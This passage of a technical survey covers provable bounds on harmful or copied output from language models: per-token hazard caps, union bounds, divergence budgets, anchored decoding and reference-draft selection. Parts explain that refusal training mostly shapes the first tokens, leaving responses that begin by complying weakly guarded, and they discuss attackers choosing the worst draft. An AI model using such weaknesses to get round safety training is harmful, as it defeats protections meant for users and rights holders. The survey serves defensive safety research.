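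Instead treating the prefixes as a discrete set does not work in general. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a sound verifier that can only run the network and look at its outputs may need about as many runs as there are possible texts. One can also train the network to have a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. But this bound depends on distances between vectors, which need not match differences between texts. The limits also multiply across layers, so if each of 12 layers can double a difference, the whole network can multiply it by 4,096.

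Even a perfect verifier would not help if the region had to contain all prefixes. In the four-text model, X has probability 0.01 after A and 0.8 after B, so the lowest bound that holds after both is 0.8. In a real language model, if the text so far repeats a word fifty times, that word is likely to come next. So for most tokens, the best true bound over all prefixes is probably close to 1, and therefore vacuous.

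The premise about the list fails when no single token makes a text bad. In the four-text model, a list that flags the unsafe text BX must contain B or X, so it also flags BY or AX, which are harmless. False medical advice consists of ordinary words, so a list long enough to flag all of it would include words that the model uses constantly. Their combined probability is high, so the bound on it is useless.

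A correct proof about the softmax may not carry over to the text the decoder produces. Top-p sampling at p = 0.9 rules out BX in the four-text model only because A's probability, exactly 0.9, reaches the threshold. If a slight change to the input lowers that probability to 0.899, the decoder also keeps B, at its full probability of 10.1%. The unsafe text BX then goes from impossible to appearing in 8.1% of responses, although the gap between the scores of A and B has changed by only 0.011. A verifier could prove that the softmax probabilities barely move in this region, and the proof would not rule out this jump.

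A verifier can sometimes include the decoder in its analysis. For temperature, it divides every interval by τ before applying the formulas. For top-p, it has to show which tokens are kept at every point of the region. In the three-token example, the second token's probability is always at least 0.705, so top-p sampling at 0.7 discards the other two. At 0.75, the intervals no longer determine which tokens are kept.

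### Where one forward pass is enough

All three premises can hold when the response is a single token. For example, a model might read a message and answer with one token, "allow" or "block". Generation then reaches only one prefix, the prompt itself, and the bad outcome is the single token "allow" after a harmful message. If the region contains all the prompts in question and the analysis includes the decoder, the local bound applies to the whole response.

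The competition has a similar benchmark, safeNLP, with small networks that sort sentences into two classes. Two tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But each network has only about 4,000 parameters and reads 30 numbers, which a separate language model computes from the sentence. The verifiers did not analyse that language model. Each region is a box around the numbers for a set of rewordings of one sentence. A rewording outside the set may fall outside the box, and a counterexample may not match any sentence.

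Small sets of inputs are another favourable case. If a response consists of three tokens and a filter allows only ten tokens at each step, generation reaches at most 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 prefixes for a given prompt. Running the network on all of them gives the exact probabilities without a verifier. A verifier becomes useful when there are too many inputs to run but the set has a simple structure. If each of 20 words has five possible synonyms, there are about 10^14 sentences. Ataei's method finds the exact worst case over all of them from about 500 attention scores, but only for one attention head, not a whole model. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, extracts the part of a transformer that performs one task and has a solver check claims about it over a finite set of inputs and a few candidate tokens.

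A local bound can also be part of a longer proof. It caps the hazard, the probability that the next token completes a violation, for many prefixes at once. If such caps cover every prefix that generation can reach, the risk for the whole response is at most the sum of the caps over its steps. In the four-text model, the cap is 0 for the first step and 0.8 for the second, so the bound is 0.8. The actual risk is only 0.08 because the first token is B just one time in ten, and the caps don't include that probability.

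## Adding up per-token errors over a whole response

Suppose a proof shows that, after any prefix without a violation, the next token has probability at most ε of causing a permanent violation, such as a leaked password. We can then bound the risk for a whole response of up to T tokens by tracking the fraction of runs that still have no violation after each token.

### One cap for every prefix

Before the first token, every run is clean. At each step, a clean run stays clean with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever text it has produced so far. At least a share 1 − ε of runs therefore survives the first token, at least (1 − ε)² survives the second, and so on to the end:

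P(violation) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T

A second argument gives a simpler bound. The first violation falls on one particular step, and the chance that it falls on any given step is at most ε. Adding these chances over T steps gives

P(violation) ≤ Tε

This is an instance of the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Neither argument assumes that the tokens are independent, because the cap applies after every history.

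With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the first bound is 0.095 and the second is 0.1. The bounds are close when Tε is small. At ε = 0.001, the first gives 0.63, while the second gives 1, which is vacuous. The table shows the first bound for three caps and three lengths. The longest length is the output limit of Claude Fable 5.1.

| Cap on the hazard | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
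| One in ten thousand | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.999997 |
| One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| One in a billion | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00013 |

To limit violations to one per million responses of 1,000 tokens, the probability of a violation must be capped at about one in a billion per token. Current verifiers are far from that precise, because wide score intervals can inflate a bound by a factor of thousands.

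### Many responses

If each response violates the property with probability at most q, and n responses are independent, the same argument shows that the chance of at least one violation is at most 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is at most nq. If q is one in a million, a service that writes a million responses has up to a 63% chance of at least one violation. To bring that down to 1%, the service needs a q of about 10^−8, or about 10^−11 per token if each response has 1,000 tokens.

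Repeated answers to one fixed prompt are independent when each answer uses fresh random draws. The bound still holds when a user chooses each new prompt after reading the last answer, as long as q covers every prompt the user could write, including prompts that contain earlier answers.

If q is only an average over prompts, the formula for independent responses can be wrong when the same prompt is repeated. Suppose 1% of prompts always produce a violation and the rest never do. If one randomly chosen prompt is asked 100 times, the probability of at least one violation is 1%, but the formula gives 63%. The formula is correct for 100 prompts chosen independently at random. A user who has found one of the bad prompts will always get a violation on the first attempt.

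Task results show this kind of clustering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. All the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. A low average failure rate can therefore come from a small set of inputs that fail almost every time.

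### The cap must hold where the model rarely goes

Both formulas require the cap to hold after every prefix, not just after typical prefixes or all those in a test set. This includes prefixes that are still clean but have already gone wrong in some way, where the hazard is likely to be highest. In the four-text model, B is such a prefix.

Refusals are a realistic example. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reviews evidence that refusals typically start within the first 20 tokens and that this training changes the model's probabilities much more at early positions than at later ones.

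*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation. Once a response has opened with an apology and a refusal, the model already predicts the rest of the refusal well, so training on the later tokens barely changes its predictions at those positions. If a response does not open with a refusal, the model continues from prefixes where training had little effect on its predictions.

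The hazard may therefore be tiny after nearly all the prefixes a tester sees and large after a few others. A proof that covers only the first tokens, or only responses that begin with a refusal, leaves out the prefixes that matter most. The network may still have the information it needs to stop after those prefixes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), which proposes a defence, finds that the model's internal signal of harmfulness gets stronger as a response goes on.

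### Weighting each hazard by its chance

A cap on the worst hazard ignores how unlikely the worst prefix may be. A more careful count includes that probability. Write h(u) for the hazard after a clean prefix u, and P(u) for the probability that generation reaches u. The chance that generation reaches u and commits its first violation on the very next token is P(u) × h(u). Two different prefixes cannot both come immediately before the first violation, so these chances simply add up:

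P(violation) = sum of P(u) × h(u) over all clean prefixes u

The right-hand side is the expected sum of hazards along a sampled text, up to the first violation. Including hazards after the violation can only increase the sum, so the probability of any violation is at most the expected sum of hazards over all prefixes of the sampled text. Keeping this expected sum small is a weaker requirement than capping the hazard at every prefix, because a prefix may have a hazard of 0.8 if generation seldom reaches it.

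In the four-text model, only B has a positive hazard, so the expected sum is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. This equals the exact risk and is a tenth of the worst-case cap.

Suppose a model begins to comply with a harmful request once in 10,000 attempts, and that when it does, the hazard at one later step is 0.9. When it refuses, the hazard is one in a billion per token for up to 1,000 tokens. The worst-case bound is vacuous, because a cap of 0.9 applied to 1,000 steps gives essentially 1. The expected sum of the hazards is about 0.00009 + 0.000001, or 0.000091. Nearly all of it comes from the rare cases where the model begins to comply, so improving the model's behaviour after a refusal would hardly change it.

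The same reasoning applies to response length. The hazard is zero once a response ends, so if it never exceeds ε before then, the risk is at most ε times the average number of tokens. Suppose the limit is 128,000 tokens but responses to a certain prompt average 500. If ε is one in a million, the bound is 0.0005, while the formula with the full limit gives 0.12. The smaller bound is a guarantee only if the average length, or an upper bound on it, has been proved.

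Proving the expected sum exactly would mean knowing the probability of every dangerous prefix, and there are far too many prefixes to list. A compromise is to choose a set G of prefixes and prove the cap only inside it. A violation either follows a prefix in G or requires the run to have left G first, so

P(violation) ≤ Tε + P(generation ever leaves G)

In the four-text model, let G contain the empty text and A. The cap inside G is 0 and the chance of leaving G is 0.1, so the bound is 0.1 regardless of the hazard after B. But the chance of leaving G is a probability over whole texts, just like the chance of a violation. The compromise helps only if leaving G is easier to bound than the violation, for example because a text leaves G when it includes a token from a simple list.

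### Replacing one token at a time

A similar sum applies when the aim is to stay close to a reference model. The total variation distance between the two models is the smallest δ for which the closeness claim holds. For next-token distributions, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each token.

Let R be the reference model and S the served model, and suppose their next-token distributions are within ε of each other after every prefix. To compare whole texts of T tokens, we define a series of mixed generators, where generator k draws its first k tokens from R and the rest from S. Generator 0 is S, and generator T is R.

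Generators k − 1 and k differ only in how they draw token k. Both draw the first k − 1 tokens from R and continue with S after token k, but for token k one uses S and the other uses R. Since the continuation follows the same rule in both, it adds nothing to the distance. The distance between the two generators equals the average distance between their next-token distributions at step k, taken over prefixes drawn from R, and this is at most ε. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from S to R is at most the sum of the T distances along the series, which is at most Tε.

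The proof averages the error over prefixes drawn from R, so a large error after a rare prefix adds little, as with hazards. The series could also run in the other direction, with averages over prefixes from S. Errors measured on other prefixes don't bound the distance between the distributions over texts. For example, suppose a second reference for the four-text model chooses the first token exactly as the original does, but never writes X after B. The two models agree exactly on the greedy path, which goes through the empty text and A. But each model reaches B 10% of the time, and the distance between their next-token distributions there is 0.8. The averaged error is 0.08, which is the true distance between their distributions over texts.

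The linear growth can be real. If the served model writes, with probability ε at each step, a token that the reference never writes, the distance after T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, or 0.095 for the numbers used above. In other cases the sum greatly overstates the distance. Take 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time. Each toss contributes 0.001, so the sum is 1 and the bound is vacuous, but the actual distance is only about 0.025. (KL divergence, which also adds up along the reference's prefixes, gives 0.032 here through Pinsker's inequality, a standard conversion that Arnon and colleagues also recall.)

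Sun and Meel (2026) use the one-step-at-a-time argument in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*. Their program, NFA-LM, generates text that must match a pattern, for instance that some keyword appears on both sides of the word "and". At each step, it multiplies the probability of each candidate token by an estimate of the chance that the finished text will match. A small auxiliary hidden Markov model defines that chance, but computing it exactly can take too long, so NFA-LM estimates it by random sampling. For texts of n tokens and an accuracy setting ε, the total variation distance between NFA-LM and a decoder that uses the exact values is at most nε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random samples.

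Another of Sun and Meel's theorems guarantees accurate estimates along one text fixed in advance, but generation may produce any of an enormous number of texts. For this proof, they bound the average squared error over prefixes, giving each prefix the weight that the exact decoder would give it, rather than trying to make every estimate accurate at once. They then show that the distance at each step is at most the average relative error of the estimates there, and add up the steps.

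The theorem is correct, but its bound is vacuous at the settings used in the paper's experiments. With ε = 0.1 and texts of up to 64 tokens, nε can reach 6.4, but the distance can never exceed 1. The observed errors were much smaller than ε, with a largest relative error of about 0.003 in the 232 of 500 test cases where an exact calculation finished in time. If the error were no larger than that at every prefix, the sum over 64 tokens would be at most about 0.2. Proving a distance of at most 0.01 at that length would require an ε of about 0.00016. Because the bound on running time grows with 1/ε², it would increase about 400,000-fold. Even then, the theorem would only relate NFA-LM to the exact decoder, which itself relies on the auxiliary model.

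### Must errors compound exponentially?

The same arithmetic underlies a popular argument that long texts must fail. If each token has probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. At e = 1%, it drops below one half after 69 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the best-known version to a 2022 paper by Yann LeCun and lists its premises: the error rate is the same at every position, errors at different positions are independent, and no error can be repaired. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun has called independence a strong assumption.

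The chance that a whole text is acceptable can shrink exponentially with length even when errors at different steps are dependent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) assumes that the chance of an unacceptable error is at least ε after every prefix that is still acceptable, and that later tokens cannot undo such an error. It proves that the chance of an acceptable text of L tokens is then at most e^(−εL), whatever the dependence between steps. The proof is the survival argument from the start of this section with the inequality reversed.

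The pessimistic conclusion requires a positive lower bound on the hazard. The safety bounds above use only an upper bound, which does not make failure likely. For example, if the hazard at step t is 0.01/t², it never exceeds 1%, but the hazards sum to less than 0.017, so more than 98% of texts remain correct at any length. The dispute is therefore an empirical one about how the hazard changes as a text grows.

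**Errors at a few tokens.** Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the hazard is concentrated. They draw on measurements which suggest that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend strongly on distant context, such as factual claims and logical connectives. Local grammar and nearby words largely determine the others. With k key tokens among n, their model is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

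where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two groups and e_non approaches zero as context accumulates. With 1,000 tokens, 90 key tokens, an error rate of 1% at those and none elsewhere, the text is correct with probability 40%. Under the uniform rule the figure is 0.004%.

But even if errors are concentrated in key tokens, the chance of a correct text falls exponentially, only more slowly. If 9% of tokens are always key, a text of 10,000 tokens has 900 of them, and its chance of being correct is about 0.01%. The optimistic forecast also assumes that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. If it grows like the logarithm of the text's length n, the chance of success falls only as a power of n, and if it levels off at 90, the chance stays at 40%. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

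In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) drop the independence assumption and use the probability of an error at each decision given that all earlier decisions were correct. They also re-examine the studies most often cited for steep decay and find that the drop in success depends more on the structure of the task, such as the number of facts to combine, than on the number of tokens. They add that long tasks remain hard when the number of difficult decisions grows with length. For such tasks, success still decays exponentially, but with the number of those decisions rather than the number of tokens.

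As an alternative to exponential decay, Miranda models self-correction with two states, on track and off track, and lets a text return to the first after leaving it. If a text goes off track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10%, its chance of being on track settles at 0.10/0.11, or about 91%, and stays there however long the text gets. Miranda proposes testing this model against the exponential on systems that combine a language model with a strict checker, such as a proof checker.

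A wrong intermediate result in a calculation does no harm if the model corrects it before the final answer. But a model cannot undo leaking a password. For permanent violations like this, the third premise of the pessimistic argument is true by definition. Even for these violations, the model can lower the hazards that follow by steering away from a risky prefix before the violation occurs.

Evidence on how well systems correct their own errors is discouraging but limited. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The study includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents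 notice a mistake and recover.

**Measured curves.** Some experiments find that success falls faster than exponentially with length. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models from 2025, without tools, on repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. They varied the length of the tasks and found that a constant, independent error rate did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed near perfect for short strings and then collapsed, at lengths between 7 and 344 steps depending on the model and the task. The longer tasks also had longer inputs, which may have made every step harder, not just the later ones.

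*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents, from 23,392 runs. One model succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would complete four such tasks in a row 33% of the time, but it succeeded on only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. The paper attributes the faster decay to positive correlation between errors at different steps. This is doubtful, because with a fixed error rate, positive correlation makes it more likely that all steps succeed together. If the four parts always succeeded or failed together, the rate would stay at 75.8%. The long tasks were evidently harder from the beginning, since one model's failures before the end of the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The average across all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5% on the long tasks, while the same independence calculation predicts a fall to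 about 34%.

Curves of success against length have a deeper limitation, because they average over texts that can have different hazards. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 10% error rate per step and the other half have none. Overall success falls quickly at first and then levels off at 50%, as if the hazard declined during each task, although each task's hazard is constant. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that a constant hazard per minute of human working time fitted agents' results well, but in 2026 he concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that constant, falling and rising hazards within tasks can all produce the same curve, so the usual curves cannot show which is correct.

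Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these cases. If tasks differ in difficulty but each has a constant hazard, two attempts at a task both succeed as often as one attempt succeeds at a task twice as long. In Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data, both attempts succeed more often than this for five frontier models in the first release. Under assumptions that the data cannot test, this suggests that the hazard within a task does not decline on average and may rise. In the second release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human working times.

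## Bounding a whole response against a trusted model

A cap on the hazard requires someone to specify which tokens complete a violation, and for some harms nobody can list them all. For example, a model trained on millions of books might repeat a passage from any of them, but a list of forbidden passages protects only the works it covers.

Comparing the served model with a reference model removes the need to list forbidden texts. Suppose a developer trains the reference without a certain novel, so it will almost never write a page of that novel. Suppose the developer can also prove, without referring to the novel, that the served model gives every set of texts at most 100 times the probability that the reference gives it. Then the served model will almost never write the page either.

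Total variation distance is too coarse for rare texts. If the two models' distributions over texts are within 0.01 of each other, the served model could still copy the page in 1% of its responses, even if the reference almost never does. Guarantees about rare texts therefore limit the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to a text.

### Two divergences

Let P(y) be the probability that the served model writes the text y, and R(y) the probability that the reference writes it after the same prompt. The logarithm of P(y)/R(y) measures, in nats, how much more likely the served model makes that text. The two common divergences summarise this number differently:

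KL(P‖R) = sum over all texts y of P(y) × ln(P(y)/R(y))

D_max(P‖R) = the largest value of ln(P(y)/R(y)) over all texts y

KL divergence is the average log-ratio over texts that the served model writes, and max-divergence is the worst case. If the max-divergence is at most K, then P(y) ≤ e^K × R(y) for every text. Adding up these inequalities over any set E of texts gives

P(E) ≤ e^K × R(E)

A cap on the KL divergence is weaker, because some texts can have a huge ratio as long as the average stays low.

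The reference for the four-text model is the cautious version that starts with B only 1% of the time. Texts that start with B are ten times as likely under the original model as under the reference, and texts that start with A are 0.91 times as likely. The max-divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and the KL divergence is 0.1 × 2.30 − 0.9 × 0.095, or about 0.144 nats. The reference writes the unsafe text BX with probability 0.8%, so max-divergence caps the original model's rate at 10 × 0.8% = 8%, which is its actual rate. The KL divergence caps it at about 9.2%, and total variation gave a cap of 9.8%.

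Pinsker's inequality turns a KL cap into a simpler but looser statement. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses it to show that the average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ between the two models by at most √(KL/2). This allows a difference of up to 0.27 in the example, and any difference once the cap reaches 2 nats. A larger cap is useful only if the event is known to be rare under the reference.

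### How per-token charges add up

Taking logarithms turns the product formula into a sum, so the log-ratio of a whole text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

ln(P(y)/R(y)) = ln(P(t₁ | p)/R(t₁ | p)) + … + ln(P(tₙ | p t₁ … tₙ₋₁)/R(tₙ | p t₁ … tₙ₋₁))

Now average both sides over texts drawn from the served model. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over texts. On the right, each term becomes the KL divergence between two next-token distributions, averaged over the prefixes that the served model reaches at that step. The result is the chain rule for KL divergence:

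KL(whole text) = sum over steps of the average KL divergence at that step

If the KL divergence from the trusted model's next-token distribution is at most k nats after every prefix, the KL divergence over a response of up to T tokens is at most K = kT. The same bound holds for max-divergence, because the product of T per-token probability ratios, each at most e^k, is at most e^(kT).

A decoder can enforce such a cap itself. At each step, it runs both models on the current prefix and compares their next-token probabilities using simple arithmetic. It applies the same rule to every prefix it reaches, so the prefixes don't have to be known in advance. This avoids the coverage problem that defeats proofs about fixed input regions.

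### Near-access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this idea into a definition for copyright. Under United States law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. A model trained without a work had no access to it, so any resemblance in its output is a coincidence, and the law permits coincidences. Vyas and colleagues call a model k-near-access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, its output distribution diverges by at most k from that of a model trained without that work. They measure k in bits, so with max-divergence a copy is at most 2^k times as likely as under the model without access. (One bit is about 0.69 nats.)

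If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for it back, the reference model will also print the poem, so the definition allows the served model to print it. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor.

Training a separate reference model for every protected work would take far too much compute, so the construction uses only two. It splits the training data into two halves, with each work in only one of them, and trains a model on each half. For any given work, one of the two models was therefore not trained on it. The served model gives each text a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose each model recites a different memorised work half of the time, and they otherwise behave identically. The smaller probability is zero for both works, so the served model recites neither.

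The guarantee is k ≤ −log₂(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two models. In the example, TV is one half, so the bound is 1 bit. When the models put most of their probability on different texts, TV is close to 1 and the bound is large, as *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) explains. This tends to happen with long texts because small differences at each token accumulate. The construction also requires rescaling over all possible texts, which is infeasible for a language model, so practical methods work one token at a time.

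### Anchored decoding

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, built such a decoder for a strong model that may have memorised protected text. The reference, which they call the anchor, is a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Their main pair is Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and TinyComma, an anchor with 1.8 billion parameters that they trained themselves. The user sets a rate k in nats per token and a maximum length. For each token the decoder does the following:

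1. It runs both models on the current prefix.
2. It computes the allowance, which is k times the number of steps so far, including this one, minus the nats already spent. Steps on which the two models agree cost little, so the unspent part carries over.
3. If the strong model's distribution is within the allowance, the decoder uses it unchanged. Otherwise it blends the two distributions by a weighted geometric mean and searches for the weight that uses up the allowance exactly.
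4. It samples a token from the result and records the KL divergence spent.

Suppose the strong model gives the next word of a memorised novel probability 0.99 and the anchor gives it 0.01. The strong model's distribution then diverges from the anchor's by about 4.5 nats. With an allowance of 0.5 nats, the blend gives the word a probability of about 0.22, and with 3 nats, about 0.77. Copying a long passage exactly requires drawing the right word at every step.

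The decoder also reduces the budget for suspicious prompts before it starts. It finds the five prompt tokens that the strong model predicts much better than the anchor does, averages their log-ratios, and subtracts the average from the budget. When the prompt is the opening of a famous novel, this forces the first tokens of the response to come from the anchor. He and colleagues added this step because they found that copying usually starts early in a response.

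The total budget used never exceeds k times the maximum length T, so the chain rule gives the guarantee K = kT for the whole response. To measure actual copying, He and colleagues prompted the models with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and scored the overlap in six ways. They report closing up to 75% of the gap in copying between the strong model and the anchor. For the main pair of models, the best settings that closed at least 75% of the gap scored 0.53 for factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 0.09 and 3.0 for the anchor alone. TokenSwap, a rival method that swaps in a small model's probabilities for common words, scored 0.44 and 3.77. Anchored decoding took about 1.1 times as long as running the strong model alone.

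### When a budget excludes nothing

How much protection a budget K gives depends on how unlikely the protected text is under the reference. Let S be the text's surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of its probability under the reference. A model that always writes this text has a log-ratio of S, so its KL divergence and max-divergence from the reference are both exactly S. If K is at least S, this model satisfies the budget, so no proof that uses only the budget can rule out copying.

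*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) states this as an exact threshold. For every Rényi divergence, including KL and max-divergence, a budget K gives a bound below 1 exactly when K is less than the text's surprisal S. Below that threshold, max-divergence caps the probability at e^(K−S), which falls exponentially as the budget shrinks, while the KL cap is only about K/S. A model that recites the text with probability a and otherwise follows the reference has a KL divergence of at most aS, so a KL budget of half the surprisal allows copying in half of all responses.

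Vijayavallabh applied the threshold to anchored decoding, using passages from copyrighted books. For 50-token passages, the median surprisal under the anchor is 159.8 nats when the prompt is the true preceding text, which is about 3.2 nats per token and a probability of 10^−69.4. With k = 0.5 and responses of up to 200 tokens, the budget is 100 nats, and the KL bound limits the passage's probability to 0.63. A max-divergence budget of the same size would limit it to about 10^−26. With k = 3, the setting that Vijayavallabh attributes to He and colleagues, the budget is 600 nats and the KL bound is 1. That budget also exceeds the surprisal of all 758 of the 64-token passages tested, which have a median of 204.8 nats.

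The length of the response causes much of the trouble. A 50-token copy can draw on an allowance meant for 200 tokens, so the bound becomes vacuous at about k = 0.8, a quarter of the surprisal per token. (The allowance accrues gradually, so at k = 3 a copy in the first 50 tokens has at most 150 nats to spend. That caps its probability at about 0.94, which is hardly useful.)

The decoder can prevent copying even when its bound is vacuous. Vijayavallabh tested nine pairs of an anchor and a model that had memorised protected passages. Near-verbatim copying began when k reached between 0.88 and 1.17 times the anchor's surprisal per token, which corresponds to a k of about 3 for the passages above. When k is between 0.8 and about 3, the decoder prevents most copying without a guarantee. This is probably because reciting a memorised passage requires about 3.2 nats at every token, so a decoder with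 a smaller allowance keeps mixing in the anchor, which disrupts the copy.

The strong model differs less from the anchor on ordinary text, by about 0.86 nats per token in Vijayavallabh's measurements. At k = 3 the decoder therefore leaves ordinary text almost unchanged, restricting only 3.3% of steps. Proving anything about a 50-token passage in a 200-token response requires k below 0.8, which is too small for the decoder to follow the strong model even on ordinary text. At k = 0.5, a language model acting as judge rated the output no better than the anchor's in the main experiment, but it did find an improvement for an 8-billion-parameter strong model with a lower temperature and a repetition penalty.

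Spreading the budget differently across tokens doesn't remove the conflict. By the chain rule, a total budget of K nats allows on average at most K/ε steps that each use more than ε nats. If the budget is 4 nats and each ordinary token uses 0.86, the decoder can imitate the strong model for about five tokens.

### Choosing among reference drafts

The budget stops growing with length if the decoder spends it only once. Draw n complete drafts from the reference and serve one of them, chosen by any rule. To serve a text y, at least one draft must equal y. Each draft equals y with probability R(y), so by the union bound

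P(y) ≤ n × R(y)

The max-divergence from the reference is therefore at most ln n, whatever the length of the response. The proof holds however the draft is picked, whether by a quality score, a majority vote, or an attacker who wants the worst draft.

With the cautious reference for the four-text model and n = 2, an attacker who always picks BX when it appears gets it with probability 1 − 0.992² = 1.59%, just under the bound of 2 × 0.8% = 1.6%. The bound is nearly exact for rare texts, so no factor smaller than n would be valid in general.

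For n = 64, the budget is 4.16 nats, and the 50-token passage has probability at most 64 × 10^−69.4, or about 10^−67.6. The table compares Vijayavallabh's bounds for this passage at the start of a response.

| Method | Budget in nats | Budget ÷ surprisal | Bound on the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored decoding, k = 0.5 | 100 (KL) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Anchored decoding, k = 3 | 600 (KL) | 3.75 | 1 |
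| Anchored decoding, k = 10 | 2,000 (KL) | 12.5 | 1 |
| Best of 8 drafts | 2.08 (max) | 0.013 | 10^−68.5 |
| Best of 64 drafts | 4.16 (max) | 0.026 | 10^−67.6 |

Selection never runs the strong model, so it can only give answers that the reference can write. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it answered 19% of questions correctly, against 62% for anchored decoding at k = 20. But at that setting the budget for a 24-token answer is 480 nats, and anchored decoding simply samples from the strong model. Selection works better when the reference is sometimes right. On grade-school math problems, a majority vote over 32 drafts raised accuracy from 32% to 54.6% for Comma-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reference trained on openly licensed text.

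For open-ended prompts, Vijayavallabh had language models compare each method's answers with the strong model's, on a scale where 0.5 means equally good. Choosing the best of 64 drafts raised the anchor's score by 0.10, while anchored decoding at k = 0.5 changed it by −0.003. The ranking of the two methods depends on how one runs the strong model. When the 8-billion-parameter model received prompts in the chat format it was trained on, anchored decoding at k = 10 beat selection by 0.14, although its bound at that setting is vacuous. No humans rated the answers, and the scores are noisy, since the main judge gave the same verdict on only 29% to 37% of pairs when the order of the two answers was reversed.

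On a server that runs only the anchor, generating 64 drafts takes 21.8 times as much computation as anchored decoding. If the server generates them in parallel, a single request takes 0.22 times as long as anchored decoding with the 70-billion-parameter model, because the large model isn't needed. Two drafts take somewhat less computation than anchored decoding, but selection then did worse by 0.033 in the quality comparison.

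One can also choose more often, for example among 64 continuations for every block of 10 tokens. Each block uses 4.16 nats of the budget, so a 200-token response uses 83.2 nats. This raised the anchor's score by 0.16 instead of 0.10, and still caps the probability of the exact passage at the start of a response at about 10^−33. But the budget again grows with length, though more slowly.

### The guarantee is only as good as the reference

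Every bound in this section is a multiple of the reference model's probability of producing a bad text, so a reference model trained on the protected work provides little protection. Vijayavallabh tested this by training reference models on the protected passages. An attacker who chose among 64 drafts increased copying by up to 7 times, within the factor of 64 that the proof allows. With reference models that had not been trained on the passages, the same attack produced no near-verbatim copy of any of 100 passages.

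Checking that a reference is clean is difficult. Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised protected books, copied nothing when prompted with the first 14 tokens of each passage, but with 150 tokens it copied from 31 of 50 passages, so a test with only short prompts would have missed this. The largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks was Comma-7B, which is far weaker than the best current models.

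A reference can also be an imitation of something trusted, such as a model trained on the decisions of careful human operators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows why a model can be close to the imitation without being close to the original. Training teaches the imitation to give reasonable probability to what the operators do, but doesn't ensure that it gives practically none to what they would never do. If the operators never take some action and the imitation gives it probability 0.0001, a max-divergence budget of 5 nats allows the served model to take it up to 1.5% of the time.

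### A guide that never sees the prompt

In *Anchored Decoding* and in the selection method, the reference takes the user's prompt as input, so a user can try to make the reference itself misbehave. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* by using a guide model G that is not given the prompt. They want to keep a chatbot on its subject, such as medical questions, whatever a user types. They train the guide only on text about that subject, and the probability G(y) it assigns to a response y is the same for every prompt.

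Their algorithm, VALID, filters finished responses. The chatbot's language model L samples a response y of N tokens to the prompt x. VALID accepts it if

log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) ≤ kN

If a response's log-ratio is too high, the method discards the response and samples again. After T failed attempts, it declines to answer. An algorithm by Vyas and colleagues also rejects whole responses with a high log-ratio, but it keeps sampling until it accepts one.

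The proof is short. If VALID can accept y at all, then L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). Each attempt therefore produces y with at most this probability, and there are at most T attempts. The complete system M satisfies

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

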